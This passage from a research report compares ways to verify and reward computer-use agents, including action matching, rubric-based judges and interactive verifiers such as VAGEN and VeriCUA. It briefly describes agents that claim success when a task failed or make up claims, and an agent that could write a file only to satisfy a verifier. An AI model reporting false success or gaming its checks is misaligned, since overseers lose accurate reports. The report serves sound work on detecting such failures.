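Matching also rejects valid alternatives, such as dragging the calendar event. *LiteGUI* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing the agent's action with a set of valid actions that people verified for each screen, but the verification adds human work at every step. Hu and colleagues' description of rule-based rewards as the precise kind is fair for rules that check a result, but a matching rule can correctly detect whether two actions agree and still be wrong about whether the agent is making progress.

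He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-CUA*, compared matching with process rewards from a model. Their agent attempted tasks on live websites, then proposed several new actions for each screen it had reached, without carrying them out. One version rewarded proposals that matched the action from a successful attempt. In the other, a judge model assessed whether each proposal would advance the task, based on the instruction, the earlier actions and a screenshot with the target marked. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter agent's success on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites.

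| Reward for each step | Screens used in training | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5% |
| Action matching | Successful attempts | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B as judge | Successful attempts | 36.6% |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | Successful attempts | 36.8% |
| Full PRO-CUA method | Successful and failed attempts | 42.4% |

With the same screens, the judges led by only about 2 points. Even with 600 test tasks, the standard error of that difference would be nearly 3 points. Most of the full method's gain seems to come from using failed attempts, which have no reference actions to match. The full method scored higher than matching on Mind2Web-Live (34.7% vs. 27.8%) but slightly lower on Online-Mind2Web (28.8% vs. 29.9%).

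PRO-CUA's "process reward model" is what this report calls a prompted judge, so the study doesn't show that a reward learned from demonstrations would beat matching. The study also measured success with another model, GPT-5, so there is some risk that its scores favor the same behavior as the judges' scores. Still, the results suggest that it makes sense for a developer with demonstrations to match actions where a reference exists and use a judge or a learned process reward where none does.

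### What improves a prompted judge

Rosset and colleagues built their Universal Verifier around a rubric, a list of criteria that a model writes from the task alone. When one model call both wrote and scored the rubric, the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. Early rubrics also included requirements that nobody had requested, such as ticket details and web links for a task to find a concert and then songs by the artists.

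The criteria must also be independent. One agent had to find the net worth of the band member with the longest surname, and picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The verifier deducts points for that mistake once, and not again for looking up Timberlake's net worth. Skipping the second deduction affects only the process score, since the final answer is still wrong.

The verifier rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, then examines the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It scores the rubric with and without screenshots, which helps expose claims that the agent made up. It checks for unrequested side effects in a separate pass.

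The table compares judges on the 106 attempts that outside annotators labeled:

| Judge | Model | Kappa with people | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The other judges did much worse with the same model, so the verifier's design matters. Its kappa is close to the 0.57 that annotators reached with each other. On the 140 attempts used during development, its kappa was 0.64. The published accuracy figures imply that only about 17 of the 106 attempts in the table succeeded, so the false-negative rates are very rough.

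This design uses many model calls, about 65 to judge an attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria. OpenWebRL's training run made 43,200 calls to its judge. If each of those calls judged one attempt, the same run would need about 2.8 million calls with the Universal Verifier at that rate. An expert took three weeks to develop the design, although a coding agent given the same principles reached about 70% of the expert's quality in a day.

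### When the record can't settle the question

In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, the agent had to turn on Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode. It opened the notification panel and clicked the switch, but the panel closed and the desktop reappeared. The agent reported success, but the switch had not moved. No screenshot showed its position after the click.

More training data can't solve this problem. If a share $s$ of the attempts with the same record really succeeded, a scorer that reads only the record must misjudge at least a share $\min(s, 1-s)$ of them. For instance, if four in five such clicks work, the best verdict is "success", which is wrong 20% of the time. A well-calibrated reward model could instead return a score near 0.8, but it couldn't tell which attempts failed.

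Unsaved files cause the same difficulty, because a document can look correct on screen while the stored copy is unchanged. Inspecting the file helps only if the inspection doesn't change it. *OpenComputer* (2026), which generates desktop tasks with checkers, attempts a final save before checking applications where saving matters. An agent that was asked to save a file but forgot could therefore pass.

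### Inspecting the environment afterwards

Cui and colleagues' verifier, VAGEN, starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these are inconclusive, it looks at earlier screenshots, and only then uses the computer itself, through shell commands, Python or the graphical interface. In the Do Not Disturb case, it reopened the panel and found the switch off.

VAGEN correctly judged 92.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks, compared with 84.7% for a judge that read the full action history and the last 15 screenshots. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judging model. The published figures imply false-positive rates of about 11% for VAGEN and 24% for the other judge. These results use labels that people corrected after finding that the benchmark's scripts had rejected 34 valid attempts. Measured against the original scripts, accuracy was 83.1%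 for VAGEN and 78.1% for the other judge.

Access to the computer explains nearly all of the gain. Without it, VAGEN's accuracy against the scripts was 78.5%, about the same as the other judge's. But each verdict took an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the agent's own attempts, so verification adds considerably to the computation required for training.

The agent trained on VAGEN's verdicts improved from 22.4% to 34.3% on OSWorld-Verified, and one trained on the next-best verifier's verdicts reached 30.5%. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026), which proposes completion conditions and then checks them in the environment, reports a similar 34.0% on OSWorld after training. VAGEN's 3.8-point lead over the next-best verifier is about 14 tasks and could easily change in another run. Sahu and Pandey found that the training seed explained at most 10% of the variation between their runs.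 Most of the variation came from the choice of data and other randomness, so a fair comparison of rewards needs new data draws as well as new seeds.

### Two verifiers called VeriCUA

Two different systems from October 2026 are called *VeriCUA*. The one by Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) is a prompted verifier that can decline to give a verdict. It may use an agent's claim as a reason to look further, but never as proof. When it has access to the machine, it accepts a requirement as met only after finding evidence in a lasting source such as a file or database, and rejects one only after two separate checks fail. The table compares its false-positive rates with those of a model-written checker program and a judge that sees only the record.

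| Environment | Judge | Generated checker | VeriCUA | Attempts VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

The verifier counts undecided attempts as failures, which automatically lowers its false-positive rate but also makes it reject some successful attempts. On ScienceBoard, it accepted only 60% of the successful ones. This is a reasonable tradeoff when collecting demonstrations, but a weak agent may produce few successes in the first place.

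Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *VeriCUA*, trained a verifier to seek evidence. A small Judge model lists what must be true and chooses whether to give a verdict or request a check. A separate Probe model, which they didn't train, carries out the checks on the computer. The Judge first imitated about 1,270 examples from a larger model, then practised on real end states with these rewards:

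| Verdict | Without probing | With probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose the Judge would be right with probability $q$ now and $q'$ after probing. If it always reaches a verdict, probing has the higher expected reward when

$$q < \frac{q' + 0.4}{1.7}$$

If probing would make it 95% accurate, it should probe whenever it is less than about 79% sure.

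The trained Judge, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 74.1% agreement with checkers on three benchmarks. GPT-5.4 with worked examples averaged 68.7% in the same role and used about twice as many Probe tokens. On OSWorld, where the Judge had trained, the two were almost tied at 82.0% and 81.4%. Training improved the small model by 8.3 points there, but by only 4.0 on phone tasks and 1.3 on WebArena-Verified, each tested on 100 attempts. This is weak evidence that its search strategy transfers. The method also needs checkers for its training labels, so demonstrations alone wouldn't be enough.

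Using the trained verifier as the reward raised the share of tasks an agent solved at least once in four attempts from 43.9% to 47.1%. Using the untrained version raised it to 45.7%, which is four fewer tasks out of 280 than with the trained one.

During that training, the verifier agreed with the checkers on 81.4% of attempts and rejected only 4.6% of successes. Most of its errors must therefore have been false positives, in which it accepted a failed attempt, and these made up at least 13% of all attempts. Its reward schedule penalises both kinds of error equally. A developer who plans to train an agent on the verdicts might do better to penalise false positives more heavily.

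### Where inspection is impossible or changes something

An interactive verifier needs access to the environment as the agent left it. Sun and colleagues had full administrative access to an Android emulator and saved a snapshot after each attempt, so every check could start from the same state. Old recordings don't provide that access. On recorded WebArena attempts, their verifier couldn't settle 23% of cases and used a single judgment from a general model instead.

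The agent's developer can't read a live website's database. A verifier could open the order page through the user's account, but this exposes private data and may change the account. Opening an email can mark it as read, and opening a one-time link uses it up. If the task was to report the cheapest flight, the price may also have changed by the time the verifier checks, so the agent's screenshots are better evidence than a new search.

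Cui and colleagues enforce read-only inspection with a prompt and a second model, and recommend a sandbox with limited permissions. Sun and colleagues allow only a fixed list of read commands and compare the stored data before and after, which is safer because it doesn't depend on a model following instructions. Wang and colleagues assume that probing changes the environment, so their Judge gets only one try at each end state during training.

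Inspection doesn't rule out exploitation either. An agent that can write files could create one just to satisfy the verifier, so the verifier should check the requested result rather than a log the agent can edit.

For payments and other irreversible actions, any check afterwards is too late. Sahu and Pandey suggest letting the agent take such an action or declare the task finished only if a judge confirms it.

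### Combining methods

A learned score can reduce the number of attempts a verifier has to inspect. Suppose an agent succeeds on 300 of 1,000 attempts. A learned score with ExeVRM's overall error rates would accept about 263 successes and 127 failures, so about a third of the accepted attempts would be failures. If a verifier with VAGEN's error rates then inspected those 390 attempts, about 250 successes and 15 failures would remain, a precision of about 94%. Inspecting all 1,000 attempts would keep more successes (286), but also about 80 failures.

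This calculation assumes that the two methods make independent errors, which is optimistic because both may accept a failed attempt that looks finished. Inspecting a random sample of the rejected attempts would show how many successes the screening loses. If 390 inspections are too many, inspecting a random sample of the accepted attempts can still show whether the score's precision is falling.

The recommendations in the table are judgments based on these studies, not results from a direct comparison.

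| Task and available evidence | Main method | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| A program can test the result | Environment checker | People review a sample for requirements the program misses |
| Desktop or phone task on a machine the developer can preserve | Learned score for screening | Interactive verifier on accepted attempts, plus a sample of rejected ones |
| Same, but with too many attempts to inspect | Learned score | Interactive verifier on a random sample |
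| Live website that shows the result in the user's account | Learned score or prompted judge | Read-only visit to the result page for a sample, with permission |
| Information that changes, such as prices | Prompted judge with dated screenshots | People review a sample |
| Old recordings only | Learned score or prompted judge | Leave unclear cases out of training |
| Routine form with few valid routes and good demonstrations | Action matching | Check the submitted values exactly |
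| Payment, message or deletion | Process reward before each action | Judge as a gate, then user approval |
| Writing or other work with no single correct result | Prompted judge with a rubric | People review a sample |
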